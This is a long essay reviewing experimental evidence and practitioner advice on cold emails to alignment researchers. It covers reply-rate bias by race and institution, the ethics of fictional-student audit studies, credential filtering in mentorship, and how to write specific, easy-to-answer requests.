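It still seems likely that some bias of this kind affects emails to alignment researchers. Two experiments, on different continents and with different wording, found racial gaps of similar size in engineering and computing departments, where many alignment researchers trained. I doubt anyone can say how large the gap is among alignment researchers.

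### The ethics of inventing students

These experiments take time from people who have not agreed to take part. About 4,400 American professors replied to a fictional student, and many offered to meet. Gelman (2010), who had also received one of Milkman and colleagues' emails, objected in a blog post. Its title put the cost at $63,000, or $10 for each of the 6,300 professors in the main study.

One commenter on the post disagreed completely, arguing that reading an email takes very little time, that professors receive plenty of worthless ones without charging the senders, and that this one produced useful information. Another recipient, Peter Hoff, whose email was addressed to "Dr. Hoffman", joked that getting names wrong might be one of the experimental conditions.

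In *Another update on the spam email study*, Gelman proposed two alternatives. Researchers could write several weeks ahead, say only that they were planning a study, and later email the fake request to those who agreed. Or they could run the study without asking and pay people afterwards.

Milkman and colleagues say they did not seek consent because doing so would have made the situation unrealistic and left them with the professors most willing to talk to students. Gelman's first proposal partly addresses realism, since recipients would not know the topic or the date, but those who agreed might still be suspicious of every unexpected email for the next month. It also leaves the sample limited to professors willing to take part. His second proposal, paying professors afterwards, avoids both problems and is the better of the two, although it compensates them for their time without giving them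 a choice about the deception.

Ethics boards at two universities reviewed the American team's plan and waived the usual requirement for consent. The researchers promptly cancelled any meetings that professors offered, told everyone about the study two weeks after it began, and deleted all identifying information within two weeks of its end. But cancelling a meeting can involve further deception, as when "Alex" in the Kansas experiment called off the meeting with Gelman by claiming a family emergency.

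The reaction in Australia was much angrier. The University of Sydney's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university received nearly 500 queries in response to the researchers' explanatory email. Most were complaints, chiefly about the deception. Honi Soit, the university's student newspaper, covered the criticism. Megan MacKenzie, the more junior of the two researchers named in the email, received phone calls threatening her career. A university review concluded that the team had followed the approved procedure.

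Academics could ask the Australian team to remove their data, and 312 did. This gave them some control after the fact, but it could have skewed the results, because people who felt accused of bias might have been especially likely to withdraw. The university let the team compare the data with and without the 312, and the findings hardly changed.

Neither team could protect the real students who write later. A professor who has offered time to an invented student may be warier of the next stranger, especially one without a university page to confirm who they are. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

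The German-language trial avoids much of the deception by using real students and a real survey, and some of the students will help write the report. Recipients still don't learn in advance that the researchers are comparing how they treat men and women, but any time they spend on the survey goes to a real project.

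## Does a sender's institution change the chance of a reply?

No published experiment appears to have measured how having no university or laboratory to name in an email affects a learner's chance of a reply. Several teams have sent the same request from a famous university and from an obscure one, but every sender had an affiliation. None of the invented students who wrote to American professors named a university, so that study can't compare them with students who did. The available evidence is about how academics treat people with better and worse affiliations, along with a few remarks by people in the alignment field about using credentials to decide whom to help.

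Krawczyk and Reuben probably came closest to testing this. They emailed 200 economists to ask for supplementary material, writing from either Columbia University or the University of Warsaw. Half the emails gave the sender's job title, assistant professor, and half left it out. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* (Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen, 2023) describes the effects of both the university and the title as negligible. But leaving out a title is a smaller omission than leaving out a university, and an experiment with only 200 emails would usually miss a true gap of 10 percentage points.

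### Elite and ordinary universities in China

The clearest evidence of a preference for elite senders comes from Zeng and Luo's experiment in China. Supposed students at the top two universities got 62 replies (40%), while those at a university ranked around 200th got 43 (28%). The gap of 12 percentage points has a rough 95% interval of 2 to 23, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

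Times Higher Education reported that the elite students' response rate was 69.5% higher, but 40% is only about 44% more than 28%. The 69.5% figure probably compares the odds of a reply rather than the response rates. If each group sent 154 of the 308 emails, the odds were 62 to 92 for the elite students and 43 to 111 for the others, so the elite students' odds were 74% higher. Statistical adjustments for the recipients' characteristics could easily account for the difference between 74% and 69.5%.

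The elite students also got faster, friendlier and more detailed replies, which more often included a substantive answer or reading material. In the American experiment, however, professors who replied treated everyone alike. Some of the Chinese gap in quality may just reflect the gap in reply rates, if Zeng and Luo counted academics who didn't reply as giving no detailed answer.

Full professors favoured elite students more strongly than associate professors and lecturers did. Academics in the largest cities also favoured them more strongly, which Zeng and Luo link to competition and more student enquiries. This would make sense if busy people use a university's name to decide quickly which messages to answer. A learner who writes only to the best-known researchers may therefore face the strongest preference for elite senders.

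Zeng and Luo blame much of the gap on Chinese policy, which directs money and opportunities to a small group of universities and gives academics a reason to back students who are already ahead. Rankings may matter less to academics in other countries.

### Requests for papers

Ibrahim and colleagues found no such preference in their 18,000 emailed requests for paywalled papers, which came from a supposed student at one of three universities. Authors answered 10.6% of the emails that named New York University (top 50 in a world ranking), 10.9% of those that named Louisiana State University (ranked 501 to 600) and 9.7% of those that named San Diego State University (ranked below 1,000). These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

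The researchers also varied why the student wanted the paper. They expected authors to be keener to help with a journal article, which might cite them, than with a class project. The purpose made no difference either.

The sender's name and country did affect the chance of a reply. Karl Wagner from Germany had a reply rate of 14.8%, compared with 11.4% for Oluwasen Adeyemi from Nigeria and 10.8% for Faisal Malik from Pakistan. All three rates are higher than the overall 10.4% because they are shares of the roughly 15,200 delivered emails, while the overall rate is a share of all emails sent.

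| Sender | Replies as a share of emails sent | Of emails delivered | Of emails opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12.7% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| Nigerian | 8.7% | 11.4% | 18.3% |
| Pakistani | 9.8% | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| All three | 10.4% | 12.4% | 19% |

Which sender had the lowest reply rate depends on whether replies are counted as a share of emails sent or of emails delivered. The published rates imply that servers delivered about 76% of the Nigerian sender's emails, 86% of the German's and 91% of the Pakistani's. Because the researchers assigned authors to senders at random, dead addresses should have been about equally common in each group, so spam filters or mail servers may have treated the three accounts differently. The reply rate among delivered emails is therefore the better measure of how authors behaved.

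The Nigerian sender's odds of a reply were more than three times as high with recipients at African universities. The estimate is imprecise, but it shows a clearer benefit from a shared background than most students got in the American experiment.

The recipient's standing may matter as much as the sender's. In this experiment, recipients with an h-index about 20 points higher had 15% lower odds of replying. In the later data experiment, coming from a university ranked below 1,000 instead of one near 150th lowered a sender's odds by about the same amount. The comparison is loose because the researchers randomised the sender's university but not the recipient's citations, and in the data experiment it would take nearly 60 h-index points to match the university effect. Still, a learner who can't do much about a university's ranking can choose to write to less famous people.

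Seniority does not fully explain the h-index pattern. In the data experiment, among researchers with the same h-index, each additional year since first publication was associated with 1.4% higher odds of a reply. The paper experiment showed no clear effect of career length.

### Requests for data

The sender's affiliation mattered when Ibrahim and colleagues sent 16,000 requests for datasets to authors in Nature and three related journals in early 2026. The requests came from either James Whitfield of England or Kabelo Molefe of South Africa. In each request, the sender claimed to attend one of four universities, two in each country. One university in each country ranked around 150th in the world and the other below 1,000.

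Authors answered 14.5% of the delivered emails from the higher-ranked universities and 12.4% of those from the lower-ranked ones. The gap between countries was nearly as large, at 14.4% for English universities and 12.5% for South African ones. The English student got replies to 14.7% of his emails and the South African to 12.1%. As with the papers, the purpose of the request had no detectable effect.

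Counts in the paper's supplement give a reply rate for each university. The counts cover about 12,800 of the 13,503 delivered emails, so the rates are slightly lower than those above.

| University | Country | World rank | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeter | England | 155 | 14.8% |
| Wolverhampton | England | 1001–1200 | 12.7% |
| Cape Town | South Africa | 150 | 12.5% |
| Free State | South Africa | 1001–1200 | 10.8% |

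A student at Cape Town was no more likely to get a reply than one at Wolverhampton, although Cape Town ranked more than 850 places higher. Recipients can also infer the country from a university's name, and they seem to respond to both the university and the country.

An earlier version of the paper contained a different data experiment. In August and September 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues sent 11,840 requests, half of them from a Pakistani student at either New York University or the Lahore University of Management Sciences. Authors answered 9.6% of the emails that named New York University and 7.6% of those that named the Lahore university. The researchers had chosen the Lahore university for both its lower rank and its location, so either could explain the gap.

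These effects are real but modest. A sender needs about 15 delivered emails for a 90% chance of at least one reply if the reply rate is 14.5%, and about 18 if it is 12.4%.

### Does prestige count more when the request is costly?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest why affiliation mattered for data but not for papers. Sending a PDF is routine and carries little risk. Before sharing data, an author may have to judge whether a stranger is legitimate and whether any of the data is sensitive, and may worry that the stranger will find a mistake. A known university gives the author a quick reason to trust the sender. If this is right, lacking an institution would reduce a learner's chance of a reply very little for a factual question and much more for a mentorship request.

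It is plausible that a sender's institution matters differently for paper requests and data requests, but the two experiments are only weak evidence of this. In the paper experiment, the odds of a reply were 11% lower for San Diego State than for New York University, with a 95% interval from 21% lower to 1% higher. In the data experiment, they were about 16% lower for the lower-ranked universities, with an interval from 8% to 24% lower. Only the second result was statistically significant, but the first narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the true effect of rank could be the same in both.

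The universities also differed. All three in the paper experiment were American, and an author in Europe may not have known that one ranked far below another.

Acciai and colleagues provide the best evidence that a sender's institution doesn't affect the chance of a reply. In 2022 they emailed data requests to scientists who had published in PNAS and the Nature family of journals, and analysed 1,634 of these requests. The senders were invented students about to begin a PhD, who named their university as Carnegie Mellon or Baylor in the United States, or Zhejiang or Chongqing in China. The first university in each pair ranks well above the second, but this had no detectable effect on replies. However, among scientists who opened the email, students with Chinese names got replies 7 percentage points less often, and most of that gap came from the male Chinese name.

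In the American half of the experiment, authors were, if anything, slightly more willing to share data with the student at Baylor. The difference could be due to chance, but Acciai and colleagues suggest that authors may have seen someone at a stronger university as a greater competitive threat.

Their null result doesn't rule out a small effect. Overall, 54% of authors replied. If a lower-ranked university reduced the odds of a reply by 16%, as in the larger experiment, the rate would fall to about 50%, and a study of this size would miss a 4-point difference more often than not. So the two data experiments don't really contradict each other.

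Supervising a stranger takes far more effort than sharing data. Gerhards, Hans and Drewski (2018), in *Global inequality in the academic system*, tested how a doctoral student's country and university affect the chance of going abroad. According to The PIE News' *International mobility not inclusive*, they wrote to 399 sociology professors in Germany and varied only the applicant's country and university. Times Higher Education's *Fake applications ‘reveal anti-Asian discrimination in academia’* reports positive reply rates of 51% for Yale, 43% for Penn State, 30% for the National University of Singapore and 29% for Vietnam National University.

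The large gap is between countries. If the team divided the professors evenly, each rate rests on about 100 emails, and Yale's lead over Penn State could easily be chance. Singapore's university is above Penn State in many international rankings, yet its supposed student did about as badly as the one from Vietnam. The professors apparently relied on a general impression of American and Asian universities and paid little attention to rankings.

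This fits the idea that a sender's institution matters more when a request takes more work, but sociology professors in Germany may differ in many other ways from people who write scientific papers. Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would vary both the university and the size of the request in emails to the same kind of recipient.

### What might having no institution cost?

A recipient might treat a sender with no institution like one from a very obscure university, or might judge the sender more harshly because nobody has vouched for them. In alignment, the lack of a university affiliation may not seem strange, because many people enter the field from software jobs.

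The experiments with universities give a rough idea of how much lacking an affiliation might matter. Suppose a sender with a good affiliation would get replies to 10% of emails, and so would need to send 22 for a 90% chance of at least one reply. If having no affiliation reduced the odds of a reply as much as a low-ranked university did in the larger data experiment, the rate would fall to about 8.6% and the sender would need about 26 emails. If it reduced the odds as much as in the China experiment, the rate would fall to 6% and the sender would need about 38. The true penalty could lie outside this range.

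Most unaffiliated learners write from an ordinary Gmail account, which probably does little harm by itself. Acciai and colleagues worried that recipients would find their Gmail addresses suspicious, but they got a 54% reply rate, compared with 51% and 14% for data requests in two earlier studies that used institutional addresses. It helped that they had used each account for at least 90 days, so that spam filters would be less likely to block it, and that they wrote again after a week to anyone who had not answered. They also named a university in every email, so their result shows only that people will answer a Gmail address when the email gives an affiliation.

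Many learners can truthfully name a former university or a current employer outside the field. Nobody has tested whether a degree from ten years ago reassures a recipient as much as a current place at the same university.

### Credentials as a filter in alignment

At least one alignment researcher has openly used admission to a university to decide whom to help. Andrew Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, wrote that many people with strong mathematical backgrounds, mostly doctoral students at top schools, emailed him about moving into alignment. There were too many for him and most of his colleagues to mentor individually. Shah (2021) put Critch's remark at the top of *FAQ*, a page of career advice for alignment researchers.

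The remark bothered a junior researcher, who wrote about it in *notes (from a very jr researcher) on alignment training pipeline*. People from lesser-known schools presumably emailed Critch too, and the junior researcher wondered why he mentioned only the top ones. The junior researcher suspected that Critch was leaving part of the sorting to admissions committees, and objected that nobody in the field had shown that those committees deserved such trust. This seemed important because a senior researcher had said that newcomers could develop a good understanding of the alignment problem only through one-on-one time with a mentor. If so, whatever filter mentors use also determines who gets trained.

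One reader replied that this misread Critch, whose advice was to get attention by producing good technical writing. Another quoted a passage in which Critch offered to find a supportive adviser for anyone admitted to certain Berkeley programmes, and to introduce them to other researchers. Critch called getting into Berkeley "a reasonable filter" for deciding when to take time away from his own research. The first reader conceded the point, but thought the offer was mainly about connecting people already at Berkeley. That distinction is fair, because a researcher in Berkeley can do less for a student at MIT, even if that student has passed an equally hard test.

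The argument for filtering by institution is that it saves time. An admissions committee has already read an applicant's transcript and references, and a researcher learns the result from one line of an email. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people ask for mentorship and a researcher has time for five. Twenty of them come from top programmes, and 30% of those would do well. Of the other 80, 10% would do well. Choosing five at random from the top programmes gives 1.5 good matches on average, while choosing five at random from all 100 gives 0.7.

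On the same numbers, six of the promising people are in the top programmes and eight are elsewhere, so the filter excludes more than half of them before the researcher has read any of their work. The researcher notices the hours spent on a disappointing student from a famous university but is unlikely to notice missing an able stranger, who just goes away after getting no reply.

Credentials are also an imperfect guide to who succeeds in the field. Shah writes that people who lead alignment research usually have a PhD in AI or a related subject, but several have become leads without one. A strict credential filter would have excluded them at the start. Even full MATS applications, which contain far more than the name of a university, only partly predicted how mentors later rated fellows.

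A researcher choosing whom to mentor for six months has some reason to filter by institution, because they need a way to cut the list and a credential is at least quick to read. But a missing credential is a poor reason to ignore a question that takes a minute to answer, since the answer doesn't depend on who asked.

A work sample or other evidence of what a person can do would be a better filter, if recipients are willing to look at it. Deng and Liu (2026) registered a trial, *The Effectiveness of Self-Recommendation Letters in Signaling Transmission*, to test, among other things, whether strong academic experience can make up for a degree from a non-elite university. They planned to write to 3,000 graduate supervisors in China in the spring of 2026, varying the applicant's gender, undergraduate university and academic experience. The registration predates any results, and the trial includes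 no applicants without a university.

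## What makes a request easy to answer, and who should receive it?

A self-taught learner can't quickly gain a university affiliation, but they can choose what to ask for and whom to ask. There is plenty of advice on both, but almost all of it comes from people describing the emails they like to receive, which may not be the ones they answer. Only a few experiments help to check this advice.

### How a busy recipient reads

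Nanda answers many emails that take under a minute and few that take longer. He told 80,000 Hours that senders should assume the reader is busy and will stop reading at some unpredictable point. He has also written that he tends either to reply at once or never to look at the message again. If other researchers do the same, an email that needs ten minutes of thought will probably never get a reply.

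The request should come early because readers may give up partway through. If, for illustration, one reader in ten gave up after each sentence, everyone who started the email would read a request in the first sentence, but only 39% (0.9^9) would reach one in the tenth. An email that opens with good wishes, a life story and praise can easily take ten sentences to reach the request.

A question also has to be specific, because even a short one can be hard to answer. If the email asks "Do you have any advice for me?", the researcher has to guess what the sender already knows, choose a topic and decide how frank to be. One mentor of people hoping to work on AI safety finds two hour-long calls without preparation much less effort than one hour-long call that needs an hour of preparation. Similarly, deciding what to say in an email is often harder than typing it.

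Senders can do some of the thinking by including their best guess at the answer. A high-school student who wanted to interview a writer for a class project sent the questions with answers pieced together from the writer's published work, and invited corrections. The writer was delighted because it was so easy to say yes.

It also helps to say how short an answer would be enough. One person who writes to experts in unfamiliar fields tells them that even the names of a few relevant authors would be useful. This person once told a specialist in bird flight about having a physics doctorate, so the specialist could send a very short answer in technical language.

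Longer material can go behind a link. Nanda likes a one-paragraph summary with a linked document that he can open if he is interested, but he wouldn't read a 3,000-word email. In *Advice on Sending Cold Emails*, machine-learning researcher Schaeffer (2023) allows only three sentences between the greeting and the signature, covering who the sender is, why they are writing to this person, and a concrete request that takes 15 minutes or less. An expert who is asked about eigenvalues, a standard topic in linear algebra, will tell the sender to read Wikipedia, but may feel some obligation to help with a small but important detail that only the expert understands.

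The advice on what to put first is less consistent. Nanda and Jemima recommend starting with the sender's background and ending with a concrete question, while in the interview Nanda recommended making a quick question extremely prominent. The two orders suit different requests. A conference speaker deciding whom to meet for half an hour needs to know who the sender is, but a researcher can answer a quick question in one line without knowing that.

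It seems better to include questions in the first email than to ask permission to send them, since a willing recipient can answer straight away. One community organiser wrote eight rules for cold messages after a stranger sent five to ten hard questions about effective altruism, emotional health and ethics. One rule originally told senders to get permission before sending a list of questions. A reader objected that this wastes the recipient's time, because they have to consider and answer one message before they see the real one. The organiser changed the rule and now recommends including the questions in the first message while making it clear that the recipient can say no.

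### What can a learner without credentials show?

Nanda and Jemima suggest that senders give one to three pieces of evidence about themselves, in a sentence or two each, because the recipient is trying to estimate how much good it would do to help. Nanda encourages senders to boast. To make this less awkward, he suggests saying that the recipient must get many such emails and that a few facts may help them prioritise.

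The facts senders give about themselves don't have to include a degree or an employer. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he is often more interested in a large contribution to a useful open-source library, or a clear account of how someone helped with a paper, than in membership of a particular lab.

For a self-taught learner, a replication is probably the best evidence to send to whoever ran the original experiment. That person knows what the result should be and where the experiment tends to go wrong, so they can judge the work faster than others can. A contribution to a code library helps because a maintainer has already reviewed and accepted it. A write-up shows how the learner reasons, especially if it includes failed experiments. The undergraduate in one of Nanda and Jemima's example messages links to both positive and negative results.

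Work outside alignment can count too, if a stranger can tell how good it was. The software engineer in the other model message has little machine-learning experience, but describes using a language model to process a company's incoming requests 30% faster after about two weeks of work and study. Those two numbers are much more informative than "experienced engineer". Nanda and Jemima also count a record of self-study as a sign of conscientiousness.

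A learner with none of these can still ask a good question. Nanda says he is willing to teach people, if he has time, when they ask something unusual but reasonable or suggest a sensible way to extend a paper. The researcher whose own reply rate rose from 10% to 25% ranks incoming emails similarly. The worst are generic and give the recipient no reason to help. In good ones, the sender asks something that only a small group of people could answer. In the best, the sender describes follow-up work they intend to do, which they should mention only if they mean it.

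Specific questions are riskier than generic ones because they can reveal that the sender has misunderstood the paper. The same researcher accepts this risk and adds that a recipient's reaction to a mistake is a good test of how kind they are. The researcher also proposes that an email's specificity should equal one divided by how established the sender is. A known professor can suggest a chat about shared interests, but an unaffiliated learner usually needs to be much more precise. Linking to finished work is safer than writing a knowledgeable paragraph about someone's paper, which proves less now that a language model can write one.

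The American experiment gives some support for including evidence. The odds that a professor asked the student for further credentials were about 2.7 times as high when the proposed meeting was a week away as when it was the same day. Professors who wondered whether a later meeting was worthwhile had too little information to decide without asking. Someone who wants continuing mentorship should probably expect that question and answer it in advance.

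### Rewriting a vague request

Marta, an invented learner, is a backend engineer who has spent four months of evenings studying interpretability. She addresses the first draft of her email to the head of a research team.

> Subject: Mentorship
>
> Dear Dr Okafor,
>
> I hope you are well. I am a software engineer and have been passionate about AI safety for some time. I have read many papers in the area, including some of yours, which I found fascinating. I am now looking for a mentor to guide me as I move into the field. I am a fast learner and would be happy to work on anything. Would you be open to a call to discuss how I could contribute, and to share any advice you have for someone in my position?
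>
> Best wishes,
> Marta

Marta's draft is polite, but she could send it to anyone in the field by changing the name. Dr Okafor can't tell from it what Marta has read, what she can do or what she would bring to a first meeting. Nanda usually answers requests for mentorship by telling the sender to apply to MATS.

Marta is halfway through replicating one of the team's papers and has got stuck. She left this out of her email, though it is the most interesting thing about her. The paper describes a probe, a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity, that detects when the model is lying. She can't tell whether the probe used only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each answer or an average over all the tokens. She writes a new email to the paper's first author.

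> Subject: Did your lie probe use the last token or an average?
>
> Hi Daniel,
>
> Did the probe in your lie-detection paper read only the last token of each answer, or an average over the whole answer? The appendix gives the layer but not the position, and the released code starts from saved activations.
>
> I'm repeating the main experiment on a smaller model. I get 68% accuracy with the last token and 84% with the average, against your 91%, so my guess is the average. A one-word reply would be plenty.
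>
> Code and a two-page write-up are here: (link). I'm a backend engineer studying interpretability in the evenings, and in May I fixed a caching bug in the library your code uses.
>
> No problem at all if you're too busy.
>
> Marta

The question is now in the subject line, so Daniel can see that he knows the answer before he opens the email. It is also in the first sentence, before any pleasantries. The question has two likely answers, and he can type either in a few seconds.

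Marta then mentions that she has already looked in the appendix and the code. This shows that she has read both and stops Daniel from replying "see the appendix". Her question would have made a bad impression if the answer had been in the code, so she should check carefully before sending it.

Her guess lets Daniel confirm or correct her instead of explaining from scratch. The accuracy figures make the guess credible and may prompt him to help with something she hasn't asked about. Even with the average, her accuracy is 7 points below the published result, and he may know at once whether the smaller model explains the gap.

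Marta's email no longer claims that she is passionate and a fast learner, since anyone can say that. Instead, it mentions a replication that Daniel can open and a bug fix that he can look up. He doesn't need to check either, because he can answer her question without knowing anything about her.

The biggest change is that Marta no longer asks for mentorship, although she still wants it. Nanda advises against asking a stranger for a formal commitment and suggests starting with a conversation about a paper or project idea, which may grow into something longer. If Daniel answers, Marta can write back with her new result and ask whether her planned follow-up sounds worthwhile. Nobody has measured how often such exchanges lead to mentorship. Many presumably end after one reply, but even a one-word answer would let her resume her replication.

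Marta could write the first email in ten minutes, but the second took weeks of experiments, so better wording alone wouldn't have produced it. A learner who hasn't replicated anything can use the same form to ask about one step in a paper's argument, though they will have less work to show.

### First authors, recent recruits and team leads

The first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done most of the hands-on work, while the last author is often the senior person who supervised it. Daniel is therefore more likely than Dr Okafor to remember which tokens the probe used. Nanda also recommends writing to first authors because they tend to have more time. He thinks people too often write to the most prominent person in an area, who gets the most email and is the least likely to reply.

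For mentorship, he suggests emailing people who have joined a team in the past six months or so. They know enough to help a beginner and are more likely to have free time. In September 2025, a new member of his own team said more cold emails would be welcome.

Nanda has an obvious interest in directing strangers to somebody else, but the American experiment supports his advice. Assistant professors, the most junior of the three main ranks, replied about 5 percentage points more often than full professors and agreed to a meeting about 10 points more often, after adjustments for race, gender and university ranking. Associate professors, the middle rank, behaved much like full professors. His advice also fits the finding that highly cited authors were less likely to answer requests for papers. However, assistant professors may have been keener because they needed doctoral students to build a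 research group, which a new recruit at a company doesn't need.

Junior researchers can rarely offer a job or funding, and their references may carry less weight. They may also know less about why the field abandoned an earlier line of work, so a question about a whole research direction might suit someone more senior. For career advice, though, a person who moved from software engineering into alignment two years ago may well be more useful than a team lead who entered when the field was tiny.

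It takes only a minute to check a researcher's current web page for their email address, and doing so may make a reply more likely. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026) examines 377 emailed requests to authors for information. Authors were more likely to reply when emailed at an address other than the one printed in their paper, probably because people change jobs and lose their old accounts. The research team didn't choose addresses at random, so other differences may have contributed.

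### Asking several people the same thing

That stranger had sent the same text to both the organiser who wrote the eight rules and a coach. The coach considered it rude that the sender hadn't mentioned this. If both had replied, much of the second answer would have repeated the first. The coach wanted senders to disclose that they were asking several people, so that the recipients could decide whether to answer and perhaps agree on who should.

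One reader wondered whether this would lead to a bystander effect, in which each person assumes somebody else will help. It might, and nobody seems to have tested it with cold emails. But if the sender hides the duplication, recipients may find out, as some did in the Australian experiment, and resent it.

Asking one person at a time avoids both problems. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2019) did this in *Short email with attachment versus long email without attachment* when they requested unpublished data from stroke trials. They emailed one author and sent a reminder after four weeks. If another three weeks passed without a reply, they tried a second author from the same trial, and later reminded that person too. Of 76 first-choice authors, 41% had replied after one email and 62% after the reminder. After the team tried second authors, it had a reply in 75% of cases. The team had no comparison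 group, so some of the later replies might have come without another email. A learner with a small question doesn't need to wait seven weeks before trying someone else.

For some questions, several answers are better than one. If Marta wants to know whether to leave her job for a master's degree, she might reasonably ask three people who made different choices. She can easily tell them she is asking others too, and each can then describe their own experience without trying to cover everything.

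A few people would rather not receive such emails at all. One critic of the eight rules argued that private messages are almost never the right way to approach a stranger, and that people should post their questions publicly. Other readers mostly disagreed, but a public post does have an advantage for factual questions about published code, because anyone who knows the answer can give it and the next learner can find it.

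### Has anyone tested this advice?

No published experiment appears to have varied the content of emails to alignment researchers. The nearest randomised test is Gallen and Wasserman's comparison of broad and specific career questions. Students sent roughly 3,600 broad messages and 1,800 of each specific kind, and the specific ones got more replies. Chance is an unlikely explanation with that many messages. If the reply rate rose from 10% to 15%, about the gain they found, a learner would need to send 15 emails instead of 22 for a 90% chance of at least one reply.

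Most students ask broad questions about the recipient's career path, the kind that did worse. Gallen and Wasserman cite data from a networking site for students and alumni, where 64% of career-related messages contained such a question.

It is less clear that the specific questions did better because they were quicker to answer. Students also asked roughly 300 lawyers how many billable hours a large law firm requires. A lawyer could answer with a single number, yet this question got a lower reply rate than the ones about work/life balance and competitive culture. Only lawyers received it, so the lower rate may reflect that lawyers reply less than other professionals. Or people may prefer questions that draw on their own experience to ones a student could look up, which would fit Schaeffer's point about eigenvalues.

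Women who asked about work/life balance got 28% more replies than men who did, while men and women did about equally well with the broad question.

The evidence for short emails is weaker. Godolphin and colleagues randomly sent authors either a one-screen message with the research plan attached or a longer message with the details in the body and no attachment. They got replies about 80% of the trials with the short version and 77% with the long one. The experiment was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 30 percentage points, so brevity could still matter a fair amount.

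Among authors assigned the short email, 44% responded positively at first, compared with 20% for the long one. But many who responded positively to the short email never followed through, and the shares who finally agreed to collaborate were much closer, at 31% and 25%. The long email also got more refusals, and they came sooner. A short message may make it easier to say yes before thinking about the work involved, which would both help and hurt someone seeking a mentor.

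These reply rates are higher than learners can expect, because the authors could earn a place on the new study's writing committee by sharing their data, and learners can seldom offer anything comparable.

People who regularly send requests broadly agree with the recipients. In the interviews for *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data*, researchers who collect data for medical reviews recommended a concise, friendly first email that makes helping easy, and some kind of personal connection. They also believed that a request from a large organisation would do better than one from "a lone wolf", which is less encouraging for an unaffiliated learner. Their advice comes from experience of sending requests, but they hadn't compared different versions of an email.

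### Why did a generic email do so well in the American experiment?

The researcher who ranks incoming emails gives generic ones almost no chance of a reply. Yet when Milkman and colleagues sent thousands of American professors essentially the same email from an invented student, 67% answered. This result conflicts with the researcher's ranking less than it seems to, because the experiment didn't include a more specific email and so can't show whether one would have done better. It does show that a generic email can get plenty of replies from some recipients.

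The email was also only partly generic. The student said nothing specific about the professor's work, but clearly asked for ten minutes on a stated day, which is within Schaeffer's 15-minute limit. Making a small, clear request probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because few authors answered requests for a paper, which is an even smaller favour.

A campus visit gives a professor a reason to answer promptly, and it makes the student seem serious. In the experiment, asking to meet that day instead of the following Monday barely raised the reply rate for students other than white men. This is only a partial test of the deadline, because every student mentioned a visit, and the reply rate without one could have been much lower.

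The team emailed only about 3% of the academics in these programmes, once each, so few recipients could have discovered that a colleague had received the same message. The 67% response rate therefore applies to a single extra generic email in 2010, and professors might answer a much smaller share if many more students sent such emails.

The date probably explains only some of the difference. In the Australian experiment seven years later, about half the academics still replied within a day at the universities where spam filters caused no serious problem. That is lower than the American figure, but the country and the wording were also different.

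The most likely explanation is still that professors recruit doctoral students as part of their job. Princeton University's *Cracking Cold Emails* includes a success story that fits this explanation. A first-year student sent a Princeton professor a fairly general email that praised the lab, described a high-school project and offered to contribute in any way. The professor and a colleague became the student's research mentors. The student argues that a good email isn't about proving how impressive you are, which is nearly the opposite of Nanda's advice. But the student's admission to Princeton was already evidence of ability, which an outsider has to supply themselves.

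Even with these advantages, a reply often didn't lead to a meeting. In the American experiment, professors agreed to meet 37% or 38% of the students who were not white men, depending on the date. The highest rate for white men was 48%.

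## What do these emails cost the researchers who receive them?

Reading a cold email and deciding what to do with it takes a researcher a minute or two, and a short answer may take no longer. A call takes half an hour plus the trouble of arranging it, and commenting carefully on a long draft can take an afternoon. Supervision takes far more time. SPAR expects most of its mentors to spend 2 to 15 hours a week, or 26 to 195 hours over a 13-week project.

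Refusing people is also unpleasant, so a researcher may spend longer avoiding an email than it would take to answer it.

Nobody seems to have measured the burden these emails place on alignment researchers. The closest evidence comes from academics who kept diaries about prospective doctoral students. The published results describe what the academics did and how they felt about it, but not how many hours it took.

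### Six weeks of supervision requests

In *Seeking supervisability*, Henderson, Akkad and colleagues (2024) asked 19 supervisors at a research-intensive British university to record every contact with or about a prospective doctoral student for six weeks. Most worked in the social sciences. Eleven of the supervisors later joined group discussions.

The supervisors heard from 63 applicants, about one every two weeks for each supervisor. Some got far more than others, and the study took place at a quiet time of year. Those who got the most requests found them stressful. One supervisor, given the pseudonym Elise, was falling behind with the emails and felt guilty about it. Another, Kit, felt neglectful.

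Supervisors often put off replying for a week or more because they had other work or wanted a colleague's opinion. They also forwarded many requests to each other. Those who replied either declined, encouraged the person to apply, or asked for a research proposal and commented on it. The reasons they gave for declining weren't always true. One supervisor, Elise, turned down an applicant because of the topic but said she had no space, since explaining the real reason might have led to more questions.

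Researchers lost the most time and effort when they agreed to help. One supervisor gave six or seven rounds of feedback on a proposal, but the applicant didn't get a scholarship and then expected the supervisor to write a book with them. Another put a lot of work into a proposal, and the applicant enrolled elsewhere. Both supervisors became more cautious, so later applicants probably got less help.

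No supervisor reported in their diary that they had deleted an email without replying. But Henderson said in Times Higher Education's *How ‘will you be my supervisor’ emails control entry to PhD study* (2024) that overstretched academics looked for any reason not to take a student on, which could mean not replying at all. Academics also ignored emails that didn't seem meant for them. The diaries may understate how often supervisors don't reply, since people who volunteer to record how they treat applicants are probably more conscientious than their colleagues, and may behave better while recording it.

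One academic who commented on the article admitted to ignoring nearly all such emails for more than 30 years, because about 90% were mass mailings. Nearly all of this academic's few students had come through a colleague or a former teacher. Relying on introductions saves time, but an unaffiliated learner may have nobody to make one.

Some applicants waited weeks for a rejection. Henderson and colleagues worry that slow or missing replies put off people from ethnic minorities in particular, who may know less about how doctoral admissions work. The diaries don't show which applicants gave up, so they can't be used to test this. Slow replies also create more email, because a learner who has heard nothing for two weeks will sensibly write to somebody else.

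### How many newcomers are there for each mentor?

Several alignment researchers say publicly that they can't keep up. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he gets more emails than he has time to answer, and he apologises in advance on his website to those who won't hear back. Hadfield-Menell, who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, typically can't meet prospective students outside the admissions process because so many get in touch. Korgul sets aside time to help people but finds it is rarely enough.

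None of the researchers who posted notices about cold emails says how many they receive. These researchers are also unrepresentative, since someone who gets two cold emails a month has no reason to post a notice. At least one new member of Nanda's team wanted more cold emails.

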